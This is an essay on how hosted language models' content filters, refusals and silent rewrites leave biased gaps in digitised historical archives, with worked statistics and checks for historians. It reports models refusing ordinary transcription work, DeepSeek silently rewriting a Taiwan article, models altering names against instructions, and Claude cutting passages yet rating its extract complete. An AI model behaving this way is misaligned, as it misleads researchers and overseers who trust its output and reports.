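Models can also change a text's political meaning. When researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat an article about Taiwan during the Wikipedia test, it instead produced a text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", without indicating that it had changed the original. GPT-5 was more open when it declined to repeat an article about ethnic stereotypes. It explained why and offered a paraphrase without the demeaning language.

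### Silent changes in transcriptions

A transcription should keep the original words, but models often change them. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on text with deliberate imperfections. General-purpose models that read images tended to substitute more plausible wording, and their word error rates rose by up to 6.9 percentage points. Conventional OCR software relies less on predicting likely wording, and its error rates rose by less than 0.8 points on English text.

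Many historical spellings look like mistakes to a modern reader. Levchenko found that models modernised the spelling in eighteenth-century Russian books and also inserted medieval Slavonic characters that didn't belong in books of that period. Telling the models the date of the text didn't solve the problem. They seemed to reproduce a general form of old Russian without reliably distinguishing one century from the next.

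Instructions to copy exactly don't always help either. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 OCR systems and models on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship (1973–1985). The prompt told the models to preserve the spelling and not to invent missing text. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" anyway, but left "permamentes" unchanged. Models also replaced the names of people and countries with different ones, usually where the page was perfectly legible, and added names to lists. In records of state repression, an invented name could end up in a database of victims or suspects.

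These errors are easy to miss because the transcriptions are otherwise accurate. With reasoning turned on, Qwen 3.6 got only 1.72% of characters wrong on the median page, and a changed name barely affects that figure. Some models also left out large parts of a page. All of them ran locally, without a company's content filter, so missing text doesn't prove that a filter blocked it.

None of this research measured whether models soften slurs when they transcribe. Ferrara and colleagues studied offensive language but asked for paraphrases, while the transcription tests covered spelling, names and general accuracy. No published study seems to have tested how models transcribe offensive language, so nobody can say how many slurs or obscenities are lost from historical transcripts this way.

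A model may be fairly unlikely to change a clearly printed slur in its usual spelling, because there is nothing to correct. A change is probably more likely if the word is smudged or has an unfamiliar spelling. One model that Lee and colleagues examined closely rewrote altered words of four to six letters up to 10% of the time, but never rewrote those longer than eight letters. Many English slurs are short, and a model trained to avoid them might substitute a harmless word that looks similar. A library with hand-checked transcriptions could test this by counting how many of the original slurs appear in the model's version.

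## How blocked passages become gaps in the data

A block does little harm if somebody notices it, because the library still has the scan and can transcribe the passage by hand. But if a script handles the block without reporting it, a historian who later downloads the dataset can't see that anything is missing. The missing passages are also unlikely to be representative of the rest.

### What scripts do with a blocked passage

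Most scripts for large jobs continue after an error, so that a dropped connection at page 312 doesn't stop a run of 10,000 pages. When a script skips a blocked passage in the same way, the output contains neither the passage nor any sign that it is missing.

Some scripts write an empty field instead. This is better because someone can count the empty fields, but a blank may also mean a blank page or illegible handwriting. A blank in a table can also become a wrong answer. Suppose a script uses a model to record whether each article reports a killing. If a program then divides the number of "yes" answers by the total number of articles, it counts every blocked article as a "no".

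The usual safeguard against storing a model refusal as source text is to search the replies for phrases such as "I can't", but Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusal Is Not Scored* how easily this fails. In one of their datasets, a model wrote "I can't assist with that request" twenty times with a curly apostrophe. The original search pattern used a straight apostrophe, so it found 71 refusals but passed these twenty as real answers. Phrase searches can also flag real answers as refusals. In the other dataset, four of the 67 flagged replies were real answers that happened to contain such a phrase. Historical letters often contain "I cannot", so a script that deletes every reply with those words would delete genuine source text.

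A text that looks complete can also contain gaps. Mauermann and Oberbichler (2025), in *LLM Biases*, asked six models to extract complete articles about the 1908 Messina earthquake from German newspapers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently replaced part of an article with "[…]", although the instructions ruled out omissions. Its version of a doctor's eyewitness account breaks off just as the doctor realises that it is an earthquake. Claude rated this extract four out of five for completeness and marked it as needing no human check. Mauermann and Oberbichler attribute the omissions to built-in safety constraints, but a general tendency to shorten long texts would explain them equally well. Editors of historical documents use the same mark for words they have left out, so a later reader might think an editor made the cut.

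All these gaps affect search in the same way. A historian who searches a county newspaper for reports of a lynching will get no results whether the paper ignored it or a filter blocked the report. The historian would naturally conclude that the editor kept silent, which could be wrong.

### Random and non-random gaps

Statisticians classify missing data by what caused the gaps. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps have no systematic cause, as when a bad connection loses one page in fifty regardless of content. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), a study of survey answers generated by language models, points out that analysing only the complete cases gives unbiased results when data are missing in this way. A historian working from the remaining pages has less material, but the loss doesn't distort it.

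Statisticians confusingly call data "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on things the researcher has recorded. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) deleted 20% of survey answers by pure chance in one simulation. In another, it simulated data missing at random by giving the answers of low-income and minority respondents a higher chance of deletion. A newspaper equivalent would be OCR that fails more often on a cheaply printed paper. If it fails equally often on that paper's murder reports and market reports, a researcher can correct for the loss by giving the paper's surviving pages more weight.

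Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) warns that estimates from the surviving data alone can then be severely biased. Gaps left by a content filter are missing not at random whenever a researcher is studying the kind of content that the filter looks for. In a study of murder reports, for example, the reports that get past the filter are probably the milder ones, so giving them more weight won't fix the bias.

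The same blocks may do little harm to other research, such as a history of grain prices, if the filter rarely blocks market reports. But a script that sends whole pages could still lose price tables printed beside battle reports in wartime, when prices tend to rise.

Saving the filter's scores would record the cause of each gap and help to find the lost passages. But if the filter blocks everything above its threshold, no passages with similar scores remain that could be used in place of the missing ones.

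A test with photographs and other images gives some idea of the distortion. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) asked models which emotion each of 1,676 images would arouse in viewers. Content filters blocked 88 images for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 for GPT-4.1, but none for three newer models. The paper notes that the remaining images were probably less intense, and they were apparently easier too. On one collection of 692 images, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.9 out of 100 on the 634 it processed. The newer Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.5 on the full collection and 71.8 on those 634. The difference between the two models therefore seems to be 1.6 points when each is judged on the images it processed, but it is 4.9 points on identical images. Losing 8% of the images had hidden two thirds of the difference, though the study's main conclusions survived this check.

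### The bias in a share

Suppose a historian wants to know what share of a newspaper's passages describe violence. Call the true share p. The filter blocks a fraction b1 of the violent passages and a fraction b0 of the others. The violent passages that get through make up p(1 − b1) of the original collection, and the others that get through make up (1 − p)(1 − b0). The historian therefore observes this share:

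observed share = p(1 − b1) / [p(1 − b1) + (1 − p)(1 − b0)]

The observed share is biased only if b1 and b0 differ. If they are equal, the blocking terms cancel and the observed share is p. For example, a filter that removed half of all passages, regardless of subject, would leave the share unchanged.

In an invented example, a newspaper has 10,000 passages, 10% of which are violent. The filter blocks 60% of the violent passages and 2% of the others.

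| | Violent | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Blocked | 600 | 180 | 780 |
| Returned | 400 | 8,820 | 9,220 |

Only 7.8% of the passages are missing, so the library could truthfully report 92% coverage. But violent passages make up 400 of the 9,220 that came back usable, or 4.3%, which is less than half their true share.

In practice, nobody knows b1 and b0 in advance. A historian who knows only that 780 passages are missing can still work out limits on the violent share. If none of the missing passages is violent, the share is 400 out of 10,000, or 4.0%. If all of them are, it is 1,180 out of 10,000, or 11.8%. These worst-case bounds hold whatever the filter does, provided the historian has labelled the surviving passages correctly. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* notes that such bounds can be wide, especially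 when a lot is missing. Here the upper bound is almost three times the lower one.

Reading some of the blocked passages quickly narrows the range. If the historian draws 100 of the 780 at random and reads them on the scans, about 77 should be violent. Applying that share to all 780 gives roughly 600 violent passages, and adding the 400 that got through makes 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%, which is the true share. With a sample of this size, chance would typically move the estimate by no more than 0.6 percentage points either way. The sample has to be random because the first 100 blocked passages might all come from the same war. The historian also needs a list of the blocked passages, which a script that skips errors doesn't keep.

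Sending passages in bundles makes the losses much larger, because one blocked passage can cause the whole bundle to be rejected. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot's service rejected only three of 1,024 paragraphs, which were about Taiwan's navy, a purged Chinese intellectual and a detained Hong Kong activist. Finding them required repeatedly halving the text and resending it.

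Suppose the historian in the invented example sends ten passages per request, and one unacceptable passage blocks all ten. If the violent passages are scattered at random, about 56% of the collection is lost. The observed share is still 4.3%, since violent and harmless passages are equally likely to share a request with an unacceptable one. But the worst-case bounds now run from 1.9% to 57.5%, a range so wide that the historian learns almost nothing from it.

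### A measured case with voters

A study of American voters shows the same bias in real data. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of 19,998 people in North Carolina from their names. The researchers could check the answers because the state's voter file records voters' self-reported race. Haiku often refused or answered "Unknown". It gave no usable label for 75% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters, 29% of Asian voters and 18% of Hispanic voters.

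Black voters made up 28% of these four groups. By the formula above, the missing labels would cut that to about 14% even if every remaining label were correct. In the full sample, which also included people outside the four groups, Haiku's labels implied a Black share of 9.7% instead of the true 25%, partly because some labels were wrong.

The gaps also distorted comparisons between groups. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the difference was 10.3 years according to Haiku's labels. Pipal and colleagues attribute 4.4 of the six extra years to missing labels, because Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Adjusting the number of Black voters can't correct this, since those who remain are disproportionately young. Similarly, if a filter blocked the most graphic murder reports in an archive, correcting the number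 of murders would still leave the reporting looking milder than it was.

Selective answering also made Haiku look better than pyethnicity, a conventional program that labels everyone. Haiku was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, compared with 78.5% for pyethnicity. But Haiku had mostly skipped the difficult names, and on the voters that both labelled, pyethnicity was slightly more accurate, at 90.0%.

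When the researchers used pyethnicity to fill in the cases missing from Haiku's labels, the error in the age difference almost disappeared. But pyethnicity added errors of its own, and the combined labels did worse than Haiku's alone in measuring the gap between White and Black voters in registration as Democrats. The true gap was 53 percentage points. Haiku's labels understated it by 19 points and the combined labels by 26.

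Classifying names is very different from transcribing testimony, and many of these gaps come from the model's uncertainty about a name rather than from a content rule. But missing cases affect the resulting figures in the same way in both tasks.

### Counts, topics and events

Much research on digitised newspapers relies on counting words. In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) published monthly word counts for British newspapers, so a historian can check how often the *Aberdeen Free Press* mentioned "machine" in June 1834. The digitised text they used dates from 2021 and doesn't come from hosted models. In a similar dataset made with such a model, a blocked murder report would lower the counts for every word in it, including "murder" and the names of the victim and the street. Refusals saved as text would inflate the counts for words like "assist".

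Topic models, which group words that tend to appear together, could change in less obvious ways. A collection of court reports might produce one topic about theft and another about assault. If most of the assault reports are missing, the program may merge the rest into a general topic about courts, and the historian wouldn't know that a separate assault topic should exist. Stored refusals are so alike that they might form their own topic, which would let the historian detect them.

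Event datasets are more exposed because each record can depend on a single article. In *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025) sent the text of about 235,000 Colombian newspaper articles from 1992 to 2022 to GPT-4o mini and obtained records of 78,685 violent events. For one event, the record kept by Colombia's Center for Historical Memory lists a bombing in June 2011 with one victim. The article adds that the victim was a 17-year-old boy whose body had four gunshot wounds. Such details are valuable to historians but might trigger a violence filter.

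Almost every article in this collection is about violence, so blocks would distort the totals more than the share. They would also affect some events more than others, because Anderson and colleagues merged reports of the same event, and an event stays in the data as long as one report gets through. If a filter blocked one report in ten, an event with a single report would have a 10% chance of being lost, while one with three reports would have a 0.1% chance, assuming the blocks were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because reports of the same massacre tend to include the same horrific details, but a killing that only one local paper covered would still be the easiest to lose.

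Researchers also use newspaper counts to study the newspapers themselves. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) used the digital archives of the *New York Times* and three Italian dailies to look for bias and censorship in the reporting of violent deaths. If a filter had removed some of the reports, researchers could wrongly conclude that editors had left them out.

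### Why standard checks overlook the loss

Researchers routinely discard refusals before an analysis. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had models rewrite social media posts and dropped any refusals. There were few of these, caused by offensive content, so dropping them probably made little difference to the results.

Discarding refusals can also remove the pattern a study is looking for. Kashif and colleagues gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to one of them. One model, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. A second set of prompts, about what action to take, produced 58 refusals for North Koreans and 33 for Americans. The researchers then applied seven tools for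 measuring bias, including word lists and language models acting as judges. With the refusals discarded, the tools could not detect this difference.

Putting the refusals back didn't help. A polite refusal contains no insults, so the tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated it as unbiased. On one word list, answers about North Koreans scored 2.16 times as high for bias as answers about Americans without the refusals, and 1.95 times as high with them. Including the refusals therefore made the group that the model refused more often look better treated. A second word list seemed to detect the problem, but only because it contained the word "can" and the program had split "can't" in two.

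All seven tools score one answer at a time, but a difference in refusal rates appears only across many answers, so a better word list or judge probably wouldn't solve the problem. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias scores. Their evidence comes from one small model, and the prompts about North Koreans may have triggered refusals related to sanctions rather than prejudice. Scoring answers one at a time would miss the difference in either case.

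Character error rates and spot checks cover only finished transcriptions, so they can show that a library's transcriptions are excellent even when its assault cases are missing.

### Older gaps in digitised collections

Digitised collections were incomplete long before anyone used language models. Many newspapers did not survive, and libraries have scanned only part of what they hold. *Accessing Newspaper Data in the UK*, an online guide, estimates that the British Newspaper Archive, a commercial site that works with the British Library, had about 40,000 of perhaps 350,000 newspaper-years for Britain and Ireland, or 11%. A newspaper-year is all the issues of one title in one year. *How we do things with words* (2019), a guide to analysing text as social data, advises researchers to ask why certain newspapers were digitised and others were not.

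Beelen and colleagues compared the archive's 2021 holdings of nineteenth-century British newspapers with Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for advertisers that recorded each paper's price and politics. About 20% of the titles had been digitised. For most of the period, Liberal papers' share of the digital collection was about ten percentage points higher than their share of the directory. Independent and politically neutral papers were generally under-represented by around five points.

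The study treats missing titles and a skewed selection as separate problems. A collection could lack 80% of all newspapers and still have the right political balance. Similarly, a filter that blocks every group's passages at the same rate leaves each group's share of the data unchanged. OCR added another imbalance because errors were more common in the distinctive vocabulary of Liberal and neutral papers, and more common in that of cheap papers than expensive ones. The researchers suggest that poor paper and ink may be part of the reason.

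Black newspapers in the United States have had similar problems. Beyene and Dancy (2026), in *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics*, found that these papers rarely appear in the tests developers use to judge OCR software, and cited an average OCR error rate of 18% for the African American papers in Chronicling America, a national collection of digitised newspapers. Howard University holds more than 2,000 Black press titles, and much of that archive was still undigitised in late 2025. If filters also react to the names of minority groups, as audits of modern text suggest, they will block passages in collections that already have more gaps than most.

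People also selected texts by content before language models existed. Governments censored newspapers, editors left out what they thought indecent, and archivists threw away files they considered worthless. Those decisions usually affected what people printed or kept, whereas a content filter removes text from a document that has already survived, and it can remove a single paragraph. The catalogue will still list the issue as digitised, so comparing titles with a press directory, as Beelen and colleagues did, would not reveal the loss.

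Libraries used to decide separately what to keep, so one library's holdings could often make up for another's omissions. If many of them now use the same few companies' models, the same kinds of passages may disappear from all their transcriptions at once. The companies can also change their filters, which makes it even harder to compare periods.

In one respect, filter losses are much less serious than the older ones. Nobody can recover a newspaper that was pulped in 1920, but a blocked paragraph is still on the scan, and a library that has kept a list of its failed requests can use it to find the paragraph.

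## Comparing past and present usage

Many historians want to compare periods. They might ask whether newspapers reported more violence in 2000 than in 1900, or when a harmless word became an insult. If a content filter has removed passages from both periods, the comparison can still be right if the losses cancel out, but this requires a fairly strict condition that there is little reason to expect old and modern texts to meet.

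### When the losses cancel

The condition is easiest to explain with odds. If 10% of a newspaper's passages describe violence, it has one violent passage for every nine others, so the odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. As in the formula for a single period, the filter blocks a fraction b1 of the violent passages and a fraction b0 of the others. The fractions that get through are 1 − b1 and 1 − b0, which gives:

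observed odds = true odds × (1 − b1) / (1 − b0)

The last part, (1 − b1) / (1 − b0), can be called the pass ratio. If it is 0.5, a violent passage is half as likely to get through the filter as a non-violent one. To compare two periods, a historian divides the modern odds by the old odds. If both periods have the same pass ratio, it cancels.

Suppose the true share of violent passages doubles from 10% to 20%, and in both periods the filter blocks 60% of violent passages and 2% of the others, as in the earlier invented example. The pass ratio is 0.41 in both periods, and the observed shares are 4.3% and 9.3%. Both shares are far too low, but the observed odds rise by a factor of 2.25, the same as the true odds. The rise in percentage points, however, appears as about five instead of ten.

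The comparison requires the same pass ratio in both periods, but not the same block rates. If the filter had blocked 80% of the modern violent passages and 51% of the other modern ones, the pass ratio would still be 0.41, even though more than half of the modern text would be missing. A medical trial illustrates the same point. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias* describes an osteoarthritis trial that had six-month results for 12.3% of the eligible patients in one arm and 16.0% in the other. It calculates that this difference would not bias the odds ratio if patients' chances of being included did not depend on their pain at six months.

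### How a filter can create or hide a trend

Filters may well treat old and modern text differently, since they are trained mostly on recent writing and can misclassify older language. Suppose the true share of violent passages is 10% in both periods, but the filter blocks only 20% of the modern violent passages and 1% of the other modern ones. The modern pass ratio is then 0.81, about twice the old one. The historian finds a violent share of 4.3% in the old newspapers and 8.2% in the modern ones, and might conclude that reporting of violence had nearly doubled, even though the true share was the same.

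The table shows this case and three others. All the figures are invented.

| Case | True share, old and modern | Pass ratio, old and modern | Observed share, old and modern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old text blocked more, no real change | 10%, 10% | 0.41, 0.81 | 4.3%, 8.2% |
| Old text blocked more, real fall | 10%, 6% | 0.41, 0.81 | 4.3%, 4.9% |
| Modern text blocked more, real rise | 10%, 18% | 0.81, 0.41 | 8.2%, 8.2% |
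| Only old text goes through an API | 10%, 10% | 0.41, 1.00 | 4.3%, 10.0% |

In the second case, the filter reverses the trend, so a fall of two fifths looks like a slight rise.

The third case could arise if the modern texts are posts from internet forums. Old newspapers mostly avoided open abuse, while forum users write insults and threats in the language that filters are trained to catch. Some modern text is lost this way, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found when models refused to edit offensive posts. If the filter removes more than half of the violent posts but only a fifth of the violent newspaper passages, it can completely hide a rise from 10% to 18%.

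The fourth case may be the most common. Modern articles and posts already exist as digital text, so the researcher needs a hosted model only to transcribe the scans of old newspapers. The modern share is then correct and the old one is too low. If the researcher later uses a hosted model to label both sets by subject, the modern text is filtered once and the old text twice.

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this kind of bias. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* describes it for studies of severe COVID-19 that miss some patients. The researcher calculates how likely each combination of treatment and outcome was to enter the study, works out the resulting bias, and divides the observed odds ratio by it. In the first case in the table, the odds appear to rise by a factor of 1.98. The modern pass ratio divided by the old one is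 also 1.98, so the corrected factor is 1, which means no change. Archivists rarely know these pass ratios. The medical researchers didn't know all of their probabilities either, and they recommend trying a range of plausible values to see whether the conclusion holds.

### How researchers measure a change of meaning

The same losses can also distort the history of a word. De Sá and colleagues (2024) survey research on changes of meaning and describe several types. A word can take on more meanings, as "cloud" did when it came to include remote computing. It can become more negative, like "awful", which meant "full of awe" in the 1850s, or more positive, like "nice", which once meant "foolish". Filters are especially likely to interfere with the study of words that became more negative, because filters are designed to block insulting uses.

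To measure such changes, researchers compare samples of a word's uses. *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) set up a widely used test of this kind. For English, the researchers compared texts from 1810–1860 with texts from 1960–2010. They randomly drew 100 uses of each word from each period, or took all of them if there were fewer. Annotators then read pairs of uses and rated how closely related the meanings were, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). A program grouped uses with similar meanings into senses, and the researchers compared how often each sense occurred in the two periods.

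The word "cell" shows how usage can change between two periods. The earlier sample has 12 uses for a room, such as a prison cell, 18 for the biological sense and none for a phone. The later sample has 4 for a room, 11 for the biological sense and 18 for a phone. A yes-or-no measure of change records whether the word has gained or lost a sense, and here it has gained "phone". A graded measure scores the change from 0 (none) to 1 (total).

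*Simulating Lexical Semantic Change from Sense-Annotated Data* (2020) defines the graded score as the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. The counts are first turned into shares. If a sense has share p in the earlier period and q in the later one, m is the average of p and q, and the score is:

score = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) )

The symbol Σ means to add up the results for every sense, and a sense with a share of zero adds nothing to that period's sum. The score for "cell" is 0.60.

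Now suppose a filter blocks old reports about prisons because they describe beatings or executions. The modern sample stays complete.

| Earlier uses that survive | Room | Biology | Phone | Score against the later sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 18 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Half of the "room" uses | 6 | 18 | 0 | 0.59 |
| None of the "room" uses | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0.68 |

Losing half of the old "room" uses lowers the score slightly, because the "room" sense did become less common and the filter removes some of the evidence of that decline. Losing all of them raises the score and makes the "room" sense look as new as "phone", because its uses now go from zero to four. De Sá and colleagues give "cell" as an example of a word that originally meant only a room in a prison, so a historian would get the order of the senses backwards. Schlechtweg and colleagues require a minimum number of uses before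 they count a sense as new, and four might not be enough, but with more uses the false result would pass that check.

The missing uses would also be hard to notice. If a word occurs thousands of times in a period, the researcher can still draw a full sample of 100 after the filter has removed every use of the word in one of its senses.

### When one text changes a word's score

Annotating samples by hand is slow, so many researchers use language models instead. The model turns each use of a word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and a program measures how far apart the numbers from different periods are. In *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection* (2022), Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid applied this method to 690 words in American texts from the 1960s to the 2000s. The method picked up some real changes, such as the spread of "virtual" in its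 computer sense in the 1990s, but none of the ten highest-scoring words had clearly gained or lost a sense.

Several of those scores came from a few texts. "Indirectly" scored high in the 1990s because of one long article about company executives who held shares "directly and indirectly". "Banish" scored high because the collection included most of a 1996 novel whose main character is called Banish. "Mg" (milligrams) changed when the collection began to include recipes that listed cholesterol.

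If adding one article can make a word seem to change, removing one probably can too. A filter that blocks a single long trial report, or a novel with explicit scenes, could alter the scores of harmless words that are common in that text. This damage is harder to predict than the damage to a count of violent passages, because a researcher studying the word "indirectly" has no reason to worry about a content filter.

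### Words that became insults

HALTT, Franzese and colleagues' lexicon of English words that became slurs, is the closest study so far to the comparison that historians of offensive language want to make. It compares digitised American newspapers from 1770–1964 with online posts from 2001–2024. Neither set had to pass through a hosted model for transcription, so the study doesn't measure API blocks. It does show that models judge old words by modern standards and that the available sources differ greatly between periods. Both problems can look like filter loss or add to it.

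The researchers began with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive words. They kept the 2,503 that had both an offensive and a neutral definition, appeared at least four times in each period, and were not very common. They then used a small language model, given the definitions with the words hidden, to cut the list to 522.

The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash judge each word twice, once as a historical linguist and once as a modern one, and counted a word as changed if the two answers differed. Runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20%, and runs of different models by about 5%, so they ran each model ten times and pooled its answers. Pro produced 48 words and Flash 36, with 23 in common. The researchers checked definitions and up to ten uses per period by hand and removed four of the 23 shared words, leaving 19, including "snowflake", "pansy", "tart" and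 "curry".

The manual check makes the final list much more trustworthy than any single run. One of the other checks is weaker than it looks. The researchers had chosen five words in advance that they expected to find, and all five remained on the list. But the instructions for the historical linguist gave the model half of the answer for one of them, "snowflake", by using it as an example of a word that wasn't offensive.

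All 19 words moved from neutral to insulting. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between restrained newspapers and modern posts, mostly from extremist forums. That probably explains a large part of it, but the starting lists may have contributed too. A word that moved the other way, such as "nice", which was once an insult and is now a compliment, would be unlikely to appear in a modern list of offensive words, so the study could hardly have found it.

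"Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the posts, but this doesn't show that the word became rarer, because the counts aren't adjusted for the amount of text and a newspaper article is usually much longer than a forum post. The counts also combine all the word's meanings, so they can't show how often people used it as an insult.

If someone repeated the study after cleaning both sets of text with a hosted model, the model's content filter could skew the result in either direction. Blocking the most abusive posts would remove many of the insulting modern uses, so some of the 19 words might seem not to have changed. Blocking the rare insults quoted in old newspapers would make some words seem to have become offensive later than they did.

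### Errors that grow with distance in time

Modern assumptions can also distort comparisons that involve no offensive language. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) asked six hosted models to judge the temperature from 702 quotations about the weather, mostly in German and dating from 1500 to 2000. The models used a scale from −3 for unusually cold to 3 for unusually warm. Climate historians had already produced a value for each month.

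Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings were on average 0.33 too low for the sixteenth century and 1.01 too high for 1900–1949. Anyone who relied on them would see about 1.3 points of false warming between the two periods. All six models' errors drifted in the same direction, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century.

Creanga and Dinu suggest that the models have learned the modern idea that the world has warmed and apply it to the old reports. To test this, they removed explicit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and ran four of the models again. The drift hardly changed, so they conclude that the models weren't simply adjusting their answers to the stated date. However, the models could still have guessed the century from the old spelling. The samples also differed, because the researchers had balanced cold, neutral and warm months before 1900 but not after. The date explains only about 1% to 5% of the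 variation in the errors, so the effect is modest, but it matters for a comparison because it is always in the same direction.

Correlation, a standard accuracy check, didn't reveal the problem. Gemini's ratings and those from a simple word-counting method both had a correlation of 0.32 with the historians' values. But correlation only measures whether two sets of values rise and fall together, and Gemini's average error was nearly twice that of the word-counting method.

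Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, found a similar problem with emotions. They took 200 short modern texts with known emotions, had a language model rewrite them in the style of earlier periods, and ran a classifier on each version. The older the style, the more mistakes the classifier made. The rewriting may have changed some of the emotions, but the result suggests that a classifier could find a trend in texts whose content hadn't changed. They also tested GPT-5.5 on 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. It agreed with the researchers' labels 94% of the time, but scored only 0.69 out of 1 on F1, a measure that gives more weight to finding rare categories. Most paragraphs probably contained no joy or fear, which makes high agreement easy to achieve.

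These errors occur without a filter blocking anything, so a comparison can still go wrong if a model labels the passages after an archive has recovered every missing one.

### Real change, different sources or filter loss

An apparent change in usage between two periods has at least three possible explanations. People may have written differently, the sources may differ, or a filter may have removed more from one period than from the other. More than one of these can be true, and several checks help to tell them apart.

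| Check | If the change is real | If the sources differ | If a filter caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the same type of source over time | It remains | It shrinks or disappears | It may remain |
| Read random samples of the originals | It remains | It remains | It shrinks or disappears |
| Process one period with two models or filters | Results are similar | Results are similar | Results may differ |

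Differences between sources are common even in carefully built collections. The Corpus of Historical American English keeps the proportion of fiction close to half in every decade. But *A fully data-driven method to identify (correlated) changes in diachronic corpora* (2015) found that the 1810s looked unusual because about 10% of that decade's texts were plays, more than in any later decade. The German part of Schlechtweg and colleagues' test compares nineteenth-century texts of many kinds with two newspapers from 1946–1990. The type of source can also affect which meaning of a word appears. *GASC* (2019), a study of meaning change in Ancient Greek, expects words with several meanings to have their technical sense in technical works. A collection with more medical texts from one century could therefore make a medical meaning look new.

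One solution is to use a single type of source throughout. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) studied language change mainly through parliamentary records in five languages, the longest of which runs from 1803 to 2026. Parliaments keep dated records and follow fairly stable conventions, so early and late records differ less in genre than a newspaper and a forum do. OCR errors in the oldest records can still look like language change, so the study removed about 8% of the oldest German pages because their text was too unreliable. Using one type of source also doesn't rule out filter loss, since a filter could block more of an 1850 debate about slavery than of a 1990 debate about taxes.

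To test for filter loss, a historian can start with the number of blocked passages, if the script recorded it. In the first invented case, the worst-case bounds for the old newspapers are 4.0% and 11.8%, as calculated earlier. If the modern set also has 10,000 passages, the filter blocked 290 of them, and the bounds are 8.0% and 10.9%. The ranges overlap, so the apparent doubling could be entirely due to the filter. Reading a random sample of the blocked passages from each period would then show that both shares were close to 10%.

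Researchers can also work out how strong the filter's effect would have to be to explain the result. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* did this for a medical study of smoking and a bowel examination, in which some people hadn't agreed to have their records linked. The odds ratio was 0.76 among those who had agreed and 0.69 among everyone, so the bias was small. To reverse the result, smokers' odds of taking part would have had to be at most about a third of non-smokers', with a similarly strong effect for people who had had the examination. The paper considered that unlikely. Likewise, a filter that blocks half of the old reports can't explain an apparent tenfold increase in violence, but a much weaker filter could produce an apparent rise of 20%.

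Random samples of the originals are the most direct evidence, as long as blocked passages can be selected. Johansen and colleagues recommend having experts label a random sample and using it to correct the model's results for the whole collection. In one example, they estimated the pay gap between men and women in Stockholm in 1920 from a program's guesses about each person's gender. The guesses gave a gap of 0.713 on a logarithmic scale, while the true gap was 0.822. Using the correct gender for 326 of the 3,271 people brought the estimate to 0.814. The method requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so historians have to draw the sample from the list of scans. If they draw it from finished transcriptions, a blocked passage has no chance of selection and the correction can't account for it.

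A change of model or filter partway through a project can produce a particularly convincing false trend. Suppose a library transcribes a newspaper in date order with Gemini's default settings. It finishes the nineteenth century in the summer of 2024 and the rest a few months later, after Google has stopped blocking medium-risk text by default. Reports of violence in the transcripts could jump in 1900, and a historian might attribute this to a new editor or a taste for sensational journalism. If the library had processed the pages in random order, the change would have affected every decade about equally.

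The library can check by running some pages from the 1890s through the newer model. If many more violent passages appear, the jump was at least partly technical. The library can also compare two batches from the same decade, since a difference between them can't be historical change. Kutuzov and colleagues suggest a similar test for words, measuring the "change" between random subsets of a single period. If it is as large as the change between periods, the word's uses are probably just very varied. But this test won't detect a filter that treated the whole period alike. A new model may also transcribe or label text differently, so a difference between batches doesn't prove that blocking caused it unless the script saved the reason codes.

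Real change should also show up outside the dataset. Schlechtweg and colleagues found candidates for their test in historical dictionaries, and paired each changing word with a stable one of similar frequency. If the stable words also seem to have changed, the sources or the processing are the more likely cause. For violence, a historian could compare the newspaper reports with coroners' records or printed crime statistics from the same county. These records have gaps too, but if nobody used a hosted model to read them, a content filter can't have caused those gaps.

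## What archives, researchers and providers can do

A library that knows which passages are missing still needs an affordable way to recover them. Changing a filter setting costs almost nothing, but a library may be able to afford human transcription only for pages that a model can't process. Each method also leaves some passages missing or adds errors.

### Logging failures

Before sending anything, the script should list every passage in the job. It can then record a result beside each entry, so a passage that gets no reply shows up as an unfinished line. The script should also save the full reply, the reason code, any harm scores, the name of the model that answered and the time. A library that keeps only the transcriptions may not be able to get the rest later, since the company may have retired the model before anyone notices a gap.

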